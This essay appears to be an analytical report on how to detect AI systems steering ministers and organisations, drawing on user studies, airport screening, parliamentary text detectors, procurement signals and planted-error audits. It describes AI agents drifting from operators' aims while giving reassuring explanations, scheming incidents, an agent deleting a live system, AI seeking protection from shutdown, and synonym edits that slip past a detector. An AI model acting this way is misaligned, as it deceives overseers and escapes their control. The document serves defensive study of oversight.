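It is easier to check whether someone sends AI drafts unaltered. In the Claude study, the most common form of action distortion was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message and the user apparently sent it word for word. The researchers had to infer from users' later remarks that a message had been sent; some users returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But a private secretary could compare a minister's letter with the AI's draft, and a match would be firmer evidence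 than AI-typical wording in the letter alone.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of AI influence based on this kind of similarity, and defines overreliance as accepting an AI's suggestions even when they are incorrect. By that definition, a perfect match between the AI's draft and the minister's letter is not evidence of overreliance if the draft was correct. A match would mean more if the draft contained a mistake that the minister would normally have caught, such as the wrong figure for spare grid capacity. It would show that she had not read the letter properly, but ministers also signed letters without reading them properly long before chatbots existed.

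### Deference and the loss of human advisers

Deference matters because someone who thinks a system knows better will stop checking its answers, so its errors will pass straight into decisions. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, measured deference without asking people what they thought of AI. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used versions of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice.

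In the basic version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Because their choice could not change the contents, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. Yet between 41% and 45% took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had determined the contents.

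The extra people behaved as if the AI already knew what they would do, although it had made no real prediction and they had no information about its accuracy. Naito and Shirado accept that this is not necessarily irrational, since philosophers disagree about the right choice when a predictor is reliable. The effect also persisted despite contrary experience in a repeated version, where the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. In the fifth round, 30.6% still took only Box B, about twice the share with a random device in an earlier study.

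Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI. In everyday scenarios such as a job interview, participants made the equivalent choice in 36.6% of cases if a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% if an AI had, and 10.6% if nobody had. So a leader who defers to a chatbot may have previously deferred to economists. It is useful to check whether she trusts the chatbot more than she trusted human experts with a similar record.

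Colleagues might also notice that a minister has stopped admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped giving that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When paid for accuracy, they sought less advice and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. A well-briefed minister would also say "I don't know" less often, and politicians seldom say it in public, so this sign is useful only in private meetings and only when compared with the minister's own past habits.

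Language alone can be very misleading. Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations that their system had grouped under authority projection. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the second most common pattern, users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant, which was the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The classifier detected submissive language but misidentified who was submitting. Human observers could make a similar mistake if they overheard a minister say that she must "consult the oracle", because she may be joking.

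Some evidence suggests that AI could crowd out human advisers. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Over time, sycophancy made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. The AI in that study wrote about 57 words per turn, compared with 15 from the human listeners, and few advisers can give that much attention late at night.

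These results concern private troubles, and it is unclear how far they apply to policy advice. A lack of human support can also lead people to rely on AI, rather than result from it. Among Claude users with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had no working support from other people, and some of them may have turned to Claude for that reason. A minister might likewise turn to a chatbot because she lost her best adviser in a reshuffle. It would be more suspicious if she lost only the advisers who disagreed with the chatbot, although leaders have always been tempted to drop awkward advisers.

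### Distress and advocacy

Users who relied heavily on Claude worried about message limits and about losing their conversations. In severe cases, some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Distress of this kind could show that a person has lost confidence in deciding alone. But office staff would also be distressed if their email failed on the morning of a budget, even though email doesn't steer their decisions.

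Losing a skill does not prove that an AI is steering someone. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars without losing any control over where they go. When a minister's chatbot is unavailable, the sign to watch is whether she can still say what she wants and why. If she can, but needs three days for reading that took an hour with the chatbot, she has only lost a tool. It is more worrying if she cannot choose between two options she already understands. A ministry could test this openly by withdrawing the chatbot for a week, though it would have to allow for tiredness and for decisions that are simply hard.

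Advocacy for the AI's own interests is the sign most closely linked to a rogue AI, which might seek more computing power, wider permissions or protection from shutdown. Blake Lemoine showed this sign when he went public about LaMDA. Sharma and colleagues found a cluster of users who believed they had a special role in "awakening" an AI, with titles such as "Keeper" and "Memory Guardian". The AI often told them the role was real. Some users who came to believe in AI consciousness or corporate abuse of AI belonged to a group in which people later ended relationships or prepared public announcements.

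A politician could have good reasons for holding much milder views that also suit an AI system. The energy minister may want data centres because they bring jobs to her constituency. Others sincerely believe that AI systems could deserve moral consideration. AI companies use human lobbyists to push for lighter regulation, and those lobbyists may have persuaded a minister who favours it. Her views would be a more specific sign of steering if she argued for something that benefits one AI system and serves none of her known aims, such as giving her own chatbot access to the ministry's payment system. Even then, the chatbot's supplier, rather than the chatbot, might have persuaded her.

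A careful AI would probably avoid producing this sign. It could encourage her to support the policy for reasons that sound like her own.

### An airport programme that added up weak signs

Several weak signs might together be strong evidence. The Claude study gives some support for this, because conversations with more severe amplifying factors also tended to have more potential for distortion and more traces of actual harm. However, the same AI model rated all three for each conversation, so one misreading could have raised several scores at once.

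The American Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried adding up signs on a large scale in a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). Like polygraph screening, it relied on the idea that hidden states produce physical signs. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were watching passengers at 176 airports for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers learned 94 signs and used a points system to decide when to act. They questioned and searched passengers who scored enough points, and referred those who then scored more to the police. The programme cost about $900 million between 2007 and 2012.

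*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural signs to identify dangerous passengers. The auditors reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. Lord (2013), a GAO director, told Congress that in three of them, people judging from behaviour identified deception with an average accuracy of 54%, about the same as chance or slightly better. The fourth found no effects that differed significantly from chance.

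One meta-analysis found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better at detecting deception than untrained people. Another found that liars in experiments move less than people telling the truth, although most people expect them to fidget more.

The TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, had commissioned a study in which SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify high-risk passengers, depending on the outcome measured. GAO found serious flaws in the comparison. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. Passengers picked for their behaviour also began screening with more points, which brought them closer to a police referral and so to an arrest.

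GAO reanalysed the 41 signs in that study and found that 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, but 20 were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. The auditors stressed that the records were too unreliable for firm conclusions about any single sign. Still, the result shows how a sensible-looking checklist can include signs that make the wrong people look suspicious, and nobody would notice without checking outcomes.

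Officers also applied the signs very differently from one another. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and the airport where they worked explained more of this variation than any other factor the auditors examined. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said some signs were open to interpretation. About 61,000 referrals at 49 airports over two years led to 365 arrests (0.6%), for reasons such as outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and false documents.

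### The department's reply and the 2017 audit

The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation to limit funding. In a letter printed with the audit, it argued that GAO's statistical methods had produced misleading results and that the auditors had overlooked unpublished government research. It also objected that most of the published studies concerned low-stakes lies in laboratories, while SPOT looked for fear and stress in people with a great deal at stake and did not try to identify lying or terrorism directly. Finally, it complained that GAO had left out what officers learned from talking to passengers.

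GAO replied that the research included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. It added that officers picked people out before talking to them, and that TSA's own plans described the goal as finding people who intended harm. GAO's argument was stronger, because a programme that detects only nervousness will mostly find travellers who are nervous but mean no harm.

The department's defence is even less help in detecting capture. The department quoted a 2008 National Research Council report, according to which the scientific support for reading mental states from such signs is strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and "nonexistent for highly complex states". Capture is surely a highly complex state, and it has no characteristic emotion.

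TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources in support. GAO checked every one for *Aviation Security* (2017). It found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites, and only 20 reported original research. Just three provided valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for. Those three supported 8 of the 36 signs, leaving 28 with no valid evidence. According to GAO, TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved its officers into ordinary screening.

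### Where the comparison with SPOT fails

A captured leader may have nothing to hide, whereas SPOT looked for people who knew they had something to conceal and feared discovery. A minister whose decisions follow a chatbot's advice may be calm, sincere and proud of her modern methods, as the South Korean president seemed to be when he published Gemini's answer himself. Most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The 54% figure measures how well people spot lies, so it cannot be used to estimate how well they would spot capture.

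This openness makes some checks easier. Colleagues can watch a minister for years, whereas a SPOT officer had less than 30 seconds per passenger. They can compare her behaviour before and after she started using AI, and ask her how she reached a decision. Several of the six signs, such as whom she met and what she changed in a draft, are on record and need less interpretation than the way a passenger swallows. However, she can only report what she has noticed, so if she was steered without noticing, she will sincerely describe the decision as her own.

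Other weaknesses of SPOT would carry over. Officials would interpret the same behaviour differently, some as deference to an AI and others as respect for a reliable tool. Observers might also flag people for unrelated reasons. GAO described a small study of a similar airport programme abroad, in which passengers picked for their behaviour at first seemed more suspicious than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance, and the researchers attributed the original result mainly to profiling. In a ministry, opponents of data centres might similarly find signs of capture mostly in colleagues who support building them.

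SPOT had an easier task in one respect, because a search could turn up a forged passport or a weapon. Nothing a colleague could find on the minister herself would settle whether an AI was steering her.

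## What can AI traces in speeches and documents show?

AI traces in a text can show fairly reliably that a chatbot helped to write it, but not whose position the text contains or whether an AI steered its author. Text has one advantage over the behavioural signs above. Researchers can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by testing it on the decades of documents that politicians left from before chatbots existed.

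### How a detector weighs words

Many detectors are neural networks whose decisions are hard to inspect. Suvanto and colleagues used a simpler classifier that anyone can check, and applied it to British written statements (mostly announcements by ministers) and Swedish motions (proposals from members of parliament).

The training data paired human and AI texts on the same subjects. It included 1,400 human texts in each language, from 2014 to 2020 in Britain and to mid-2021 in Sweden. A Gemini model summarised each one, and an AI model then wrote a new text from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the British ones.

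The classifier gives a weight to every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, that occurs often enough in the training paragraphs. The starting weight is

w = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ is the number of times the word occurs in AI texts and c₀ the number of times it occurs in human texts. A word that occurs 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts at +0.5, and a word that only the humans used starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights. If the classifier mistakes human paragraphs for AI ones, the weights of the words in them go down, and the opposite mistake pushes weights up. To judge a new text, the classifier computes a "classification sum":

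s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the number of times the first word or pair occurs in the text, and α is a constant. A sum of zero or more means "AI", and a negative sum means "human".

One AI-written paragraph in the study had a sum of 13.6. It contained the phrase "United Kingdom", where human authors more often wrote "UK". Changing that phrase alone cut the sum to 8.8, and six more synonym swaps cut it to 2.9. Suvanto and colleagues conclude that simple synonym swaps do not defeat the classifier, since the sum was still positive. However, when they searched British statements paragraph by paragraph, they ignored any paragraph with a sum between −5 and 5 to avoid false alarms, so those seven small edits would have been enough for this one to be ignored.

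The classifier was right on 95.0% of the English and 97.2% of the Swedish training-period paragraphs that the researchers had held back for testing.

### AI drafting in two parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues then ran the classifier on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. On whole texts, it flagged 2.1% of British statements from the first four months of 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. When they ran it on each paragraph separately and counted every text with at least one flagged paragraph, the figures were 15.5% and 9.4%. The Swedish figure amounts to around 300 motions, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*.

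None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", then read every match.

The Swedish whole-text result is the strongest of the four. In the 2021–22 session, which ended before ChatGPT came out, the classifier flagged only one motion, so false alarms can explain very little of the later 6.5%. The British whole-text result rests on much less evidence. The rate stayed below 0.3% until the end of 2025, and the 2.1% figure covers only four months, which at the usual pace of publication amounts to about six statements.

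The British paragraph figure is larger but more prone to error, because a statement has about 12 paragraphs on average and the classifier can misjudge any of them.

### How many of the British flags are wrong

The paragraph test flagged 2.35% of British statements from 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so these were almost certainly all false positives. Suppose the same false-positive rate, f, applied in later years, and that the classifier caught every statement containing AI text. If p is the true share of such statements, the flagged share r is

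r = p + (1 − p) × f, so p = (r − f) / (1 − f)

In 2023 the test flagged 4.44% of statements. The formula gives p = 2.1%, so the other 2.3% were human statements that the test flagged by mistake, about half of all flags. In 2026 the test flagged 15.45% of statements and p was 13.4%, so only about 13% of the flags were false.

These results depend heavily on the choice of 2021. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nearly all flags from 2022 should also be false positives, and the rate that year was 3.51%. The table shows the share of false flags under each rate.

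| Year | Statements flagged | False flags, using the 2021 rate (2.35%) | False flags, using the 2022 rate (3.51%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4.44% | 52% | 78% |
| 2024 | 6.09% | 37% | 56% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 27% | 41% |
| 2026 (to April) | 15.45% | 13% | 20% |

With roughly 770 statements a year, the two rates correspond to about 18 and 27 mistaken flags, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 2023 figure is therefore almost useless as evidence of AI drafting, since from half to over three-quarters of the flags could be wrong. The 2026 figure is much stronger evidence.

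The assumption of perfect sensitivity matters less for this purpose. If the classifier caught only half of the statements that contain AI text, the true share in 2026 would be 27% instead of 13%, but about 11% of the flags would still be false.

More seriously, the false-positive rate may have risen since 2021. Britain changed government in July 2024, and all the human training texts date from Conservative-led governments, so the classifier might mistake the new ministers' phrasing for AI text. But the change of government would not explain why the rate of flagging nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. People may also have begun to write more like chatbots without using them. However, the false-positive rate would have to be more than six times its 2021 level to account for every flag in 2026, which seems unlikely.

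The growth may look steeper than it was, because the classifier was trained on text from recent models and may have missed text that politicians produced with 2023 models.

An error share of 13% is tolerable for estimating how common AI drafting is, but far too high for accusing a particular minister, which requires a higher cut-off for the classification sum. Raising the cut-off from 5 to about 8 brought the false-positive rate on the 2021 statements close to zero, and the classifier could still classify around 90% of them.

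### Speeches in other parliaments

In September 2026 The Economist published an analysis of speeches in several legislatures. It used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on contributions of more than 100 words. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what Canadian MPs said in late 2025, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), a Canadian Press report. *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a version of the Economist article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, gives a figure of about one word in ten for British parliamentary debates.

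Smith (2026), a journalist who covers the Canadian parliament, suspected in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the Canadian figure was too high, pointing out that detectors make mistakes and that Canadian MPs recite a great deal of formulaic material. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) lends some support to the point about formulaic material, citing research in which human-written literature reviews, which are also formal and formulaic, were especially prone to false positives.

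A small check on the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, answers this objection quite well. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) took 300 extracts from speeches made before ChatGPT and paired each with a later extract of similar length from the same type of business. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts and 43 of the later ones. Welsh politicians surely used stock phrases before 2022 too, so stock phrases alone cannot explain the difference. With no false flags in 300 extracts, the true false-positive rate was probably below 1%, which would make at most about three of the 43 flags wrong. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 27% after the 2026 election, and the flagged extracts included ministers' prepared responses.

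Detectors also miss AI content. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran Pangram on nearly 30,000 pieces of text from American election campaigns. It flagged 7.6% of them, and the researchers found only one website that disclosed AI content. Among 129 candidates whose spending reports mentioned AI tools, the text and image detectors found no AI content for 48%.

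Some of those candidates had probably not written anything with AI, since the tools they most often paid for handle voter outreach and phone calls. Still, a negative result from a detector is weak evidence that a politician's office does not use AI.

### Second-language writers and human readers

AI-text detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In an experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

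According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its own tool showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. The paper mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors and human readers may also mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

Some detectors wrongly flag second-language writers' work as AI-generated even when the text is long. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on a collection of academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, with a median length of 950 words. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

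Professional human editing also changed the false-positive rate, lowering it from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector, MAGE, and raising it from 25.2% to 31.6% for another, Fast-DetectGPT. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The team ran the detectors with their default settings, so a rate of 100% probably reflects a badly chosen cut-off more than anything about second-language English. But a parliamentary official who downloaded one of these tools would get the same cut-off, and many legislators work in a second language and have staff who polish their drafts.

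Most people can't reliably recognise AI writing by eye. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants told AI-written self-descriptions from human ones with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. It also cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Regular chatbot users may be an exception. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) gave readers sets of 60 articles, half of them AI-generated. Five experts who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate at identifying the AI-generated articles, while non-experts performed close to chance. The sample of experts is tiny, but the result suggests that a private secretary who drafts with ChatGPT every day could be better at spotting AI text in the energy minister's letters than a colleague who has never used it.

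### AI-typical words in unscripted speech

A popular shortcut is to look for words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", but lists of these words go out of date quickly. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that "delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. It links the fall to updated models and growing public awareness of AI writing. *how does congressmember use ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks such words through ten years of speeches in the US Congress. Its author admits that a rise in the words cannot prove a rise in AI use.

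The caution is justified, because people seem to pick up these words and then use them unaided. In written text, it is hard to tell whether the writer has adopted a word or a chatbot put it there. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a rise in AI-associated words in news writing, but journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles. Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem.

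Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, and the overall increase was moderate but statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no significant overall change. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm", also on the list, became significantly rarer. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the shift or the language was changing anyway.

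Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence of a causal link in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended to podcasts from April 2026. They analysed over 800,000 episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using a blend of other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later dropped to 15% below, perhaps because speakers had learned to avoid it, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed above their estimates.

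The same team then tested whether a short chat can change a person's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

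The spread of AI vocabulary into human speech is AI influence in the broad sense, and it happened without people's awareness, but it affected their word choice rather than their opinions. If an energy minister starts saying "meticulous" in unscripted interviews, she may have picked it up from her chatbot, from a colleague who uses one, or from a podcast. The spread of such words also makes detectors' older error rates less reliable. A detector that rarely flagged human writing in 2021 may flag it more often once people have adopted the vocabulary it looks for.

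### From an AI draft to a steered author

Suppose a detector correctly flags the minister's speech in favour of the data centres. The flag supports the claim that a chatbot drafted some of the speech, but not the separate claims that the AI gave her the policy or that it is steering her.

Suvanto and colleagues' training set shows why. Each AI text in it was an AI rewrite of a summary of something a human politician had already put forward, so the classifier learned to flag AI wording of a person's position. They chose this method because they thought a parliamentarian would realistically start with a few key points and have a chatbot write them up. If they are right, most correct flags come from texts whose authors already knew what they wanted to argue.

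Politicians also have ordinary reasons to draft with AI. Davey (2026) argues in *The Slop Gap* that chatbots have made it much easier for the public to write to MPs, and that MPs face a flood of letters as a result. Davey also notes that the press has criticised MPs for using AI to reply.

An AI can also supply a position without leaving a trace in the wording. Several Canadian MPs told The Canadian Press that they use AI for research. One of them, Luc Berthold, said he would probably use an AI's sentence if it was "really good", but that AI usually fails to capture how he wants to express himself. Ben Carr, who does not use AI, thought that MPs could still represent their communities while using it to help generate their views. No test described here would detect an MP who took a view from a chatbot and explained it in his own words. Scott Reid consulted an AI during question period to find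 out which rule a heckler was breaking, and no detector would pick that up either.

There is a little evidence on whether people who draft with AI also adopt its positions. The Pakistani judges' opinions became more AI-like in wording but showed little sign of taking on the models' progressive leanings. Chalmers University of Technology reports no significant difference in AI use between political parties, and Allen found AI-generated speech across all the major Welsh parties. Parties that vote against each other are using the same kind of tool, so it cannot be moving them all strongly to one side. A small influence could still go unnoticed, especially on a subject like data centres, where the main parties might agree.

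When a detector flags a speech, it is often unclear who drafted the text. Smith notes that Canadian MPs rely on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can use speeches written by civil servants. AI wording in a minister's speech may therefore come from an official she has never met. The AI had no part in the decision if the official only asked a chatbot to improve the style of an agreed policy, but it may have shaped the decision before the minister saw it if he asked what the policy should be. A detector could give the same result in both cases, and only the official's prompts or earlier drafts would show which had happened.

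Even proof that the chatbot suggested the policy would not show that it steered her. She might have read its reasons, asked her engineers to check the figures for spare grid capacity, and agreed. That would be persuasion, and possibly good advice. To show capture, an observer would need to know that she would have kept following the chatbot even if the engineers had found different figures, and the observer cannot learn that from the text of a speech.

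## Which signs would show in an organisation's decisions and records?

Public records can show that an organisation depends on an AI system, but they rarely show whether the organisation's decisions still serve its own aims. Staff and auditors can learn more, mainly by checking whether people notice when the system is wrong. These checks matter because an AI could steer a ministry even if no one there behaves oddly and no speech contains AI wording.

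### An authorised system that drifts

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe "institutional compromise", in which an organisation could lose control of an AI system it installed itself. Under economic or political pressure, the organisation gives deep access to its operations to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent optimises for whatever measure its operators set, such as cost or speed, and drifts away from what they actually want. When they question a decision, it gives reasons that satisfy them.

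In an invented example, a defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies, with access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets. The ministry deploys it quickly, with little testing. The system begins to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats and to make purchases that depart from commanders' intentions. Its explanations hide how much it is deciding alone. After six months, the armed forces can hardly override it without disrupting their supplies, and they discover the problem only when fighting starts and forward positions run short.

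This would be capture of the organisation, even though the commanders never change their minds. Everyone knows which system is operating, but it is hard to recognise that it is doing something wrong when each decision looks like a gain in efficiency.

Little evidence supports the model so far. Bollinger and colleagues spent 12 weeks reviewing the literature and interviewing 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). They describe their frameworks as exploratory because nobody has confirmed a real incident to test them on.

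They do argue that the scenario needs no capability that current systems lack. One of their precedents is an incident in December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. This is a weak precedent for gradual drift, because such an outage is obvious.

Their other precedent comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It found 698 credible incidents related to "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight, in more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, though this may be partly because more people were using agents and posting about them. The transcripts show that deployed systems sometimes deceive users and ignore instructions,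 but they provide little evidence about how often this would happen inside a ministry or whether staff would miss it.

### Signs in public records

Bollinger and colleagues suggest several changes that an outsider could follow through procurement databases, company filings, freedom-of-information requests and job advertisements.

The first sign is that spending becomes concentrated among fewer suppliers. Economists measure this by squaring each supplier's share of spending and adding up the results. Four equal suppliers give 0.25, while one supplier with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. If an energy ministry's figure doubled after it began using an AI system to score bids, the increase would be worth investigating.

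A suspicious decision may well have an ordinary explanation. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO bought Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system from the American company Palantir, without a competition. The purchase took six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history. An alliance in a hurry, buying a product that nine of its members already used, would do the same without AI steering it. Concentration can also result from ordinary regulatory capture, in which an industry's lobbyists win over officials.

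Another sign is a budget that diverges from stated strategy. The energy ministry might declare household bills its priority and then spend most of its new money on connecting data centres. This is probably the most useful of the public signs, because it rests on comparing what the organisation does with what it claims to want. But governments often depart from their strategies for other reasons, such as a cold winter, a coalition deal or a change of minister.

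Contract changes can also widen a system's role step by step, so that nobody decides to hand over so much at once. In April 2026, CDO Magazine's *Palantir's Maven AI Set for Long-Term Pentagon Use* reported that Maven would become an official programme of record, a long-term fixture of the American military. Organisations extend tools that work, so an outsider would need to know whether the system's performance justified the wider role or whether staff could no longer manage without it.

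Changes in how an organisation describes its work are easier to track, but they are weaker evidence that AI is steering it. An organisation may switch from calling its work "AI-assisted" to calling it "AI-driven". Executives have commercial reasons to make that switch even if little else has changed, and an organisation worried about criticism can keep saying "AI-assisted" while handing more decisions to AI.

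Finally, safety staff may disappear from professional networks, and safety roles from job advertisements. Having fewer people check a system makes errors more likely to get through, whatever the reason for the cuts. But the cuts are poor evidence that the AI caused them, since organisations often cut safety teams when money is short.

Many of these records go back decades, so an analyst can look for changes that begin when an organisation adopts an AI system. The share of ministries that showed the same pattern in the 1990s would give a false-positive rate.

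Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement, budget and regulatory records as easy to monitor but of only medium value for detection. They conclude that open sources may reveal the later effects of institutional compromise but are "unlikely to catch the compromise directly". A security engineer they interviewed had spent years trying to flag anomalous computer behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Lists of known threats compiled by people had worked better, but there are no known cases of capture to list.

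### What insiders could measure

Another interviewee, a software engineer, said that developers gave agents too much freedom, reviewed their work less critically over time, and lost track of what the agents had done. This can happen even when an agent behaves normally, so Bollinger and colleagues suggest monitoring how people respond to it. Useful measures are how long staff spend on each review, how often they override the system, whether work can continue without it, and whether rival organisations that use it make the same mistakes.

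The rate at which an organisation makes decisions doesn't show how long its staff spent reviewing each one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of their war on Iran in February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers working twelve hours each would have had more than an hour per target, and staff can review targets before a war begins. A monitor would need the actual time spent on each case, and would learn more from how that time varies. Reviewers who take 40 seconds over every application, including the ones that contradict the engineers' report, are probably not reading them.

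One test of dependence is whether work can continue without the system. The Pentagon faced a version of this test in 2026, when it ordered the removal of Anthropic's tools, which had become part of Maven. Jeans and Stone, two journalists who covered the order, describe the task as messy and potentially costly. That difficulty is good evidence of heavy reliance. The order itself is some evidence against capture, because the Pentagon could still decide against a system it depended on.

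It is harder for an organisation to see from the inside that its decisions are converging with its rivals'. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a single supplier's agent may serve hundreds of organisations at once, and no client can see patterns across the others. If an energy regulator and a competition authority reach the same conclusions, they may both be right, so shared mistakes are better evidence of a common model than shared answers are. Suppose both review the same 1,000 cases and each gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on only two or three cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000). If both follow one model, they could share all 50 errors. Some cases are hard for everybody, so the overlap should be compared with how often both bodies were wrong on the same case before they adopted the model.

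### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, looks like a direct measure of independence. It can mislead in both directions.

Suppose the energy ministry uses an AI system to recommend approving or refusing 1,000 grid applications, and the system is right 95% of the time. Perfect reviewers would override its 50 errors and nothing else. If the staff override only five recommendations, they may be accepting the rest without properly checking them. Or the supplier may have improved the system so that it now makes only five errors, and the staff caught them all.

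In general, let N be the number of cases, e the share the system gets wrong, c the share of its errors that staff catch, and w the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly reject. The expected number of overrides is

N × e × c + N × (1 − e) × w

The override count depends on three unknowns, so very different offices can produce the same count. An auditor can tell them apart by planting 40 incorrect recommendations in the queue, counting how many the staff catch, and withdrawing the rest before they take effect.

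| Office | Genuine errors in 1,000 cases | Overrides | Genuine errors caught | Planted errors caught, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better system, perfect reviewers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| 95% system, inattentive reviewers | 50 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% system, perfect reviewers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 95% system, reviewers who reject one case in 20 at random | 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

The last office is the most troubling because its staff have read nothing, yet they record exactly as many overrides as perfect reviewers would. A manager who set a target for overrides might get this result.

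The planted errors can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors got through. If staff catch 10% of the planted errors and make five justified overrides, the system probably made about 50 genuine errors, of which about 45 got through. This estimate is rough. If staff caught 4 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 3% to 24%, so the system could have made anywhere from about 20 to 180 genuine errors. Forty planted errors are enough to distinguish an attentive office from an inattentive one, but too few to measure precisely what share of errors an inattentive office misses.

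Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags. With an AI system, the method also directly tests whether decisions still respond to the evidence, because the recommendation contradicts the file.

However, the auditor must know the right answer, which is possible when an application contains a wrong capacity figure but not when the question is whether data centres should jump the queue. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as genuine ones, and staff who learn when a test is running will read more carefully that week. Even a perfect score would show only that officials catch errors in individual cases, and an AI could steer the ministry's policy without making any such errors.

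### How often officials miss a machine's errors

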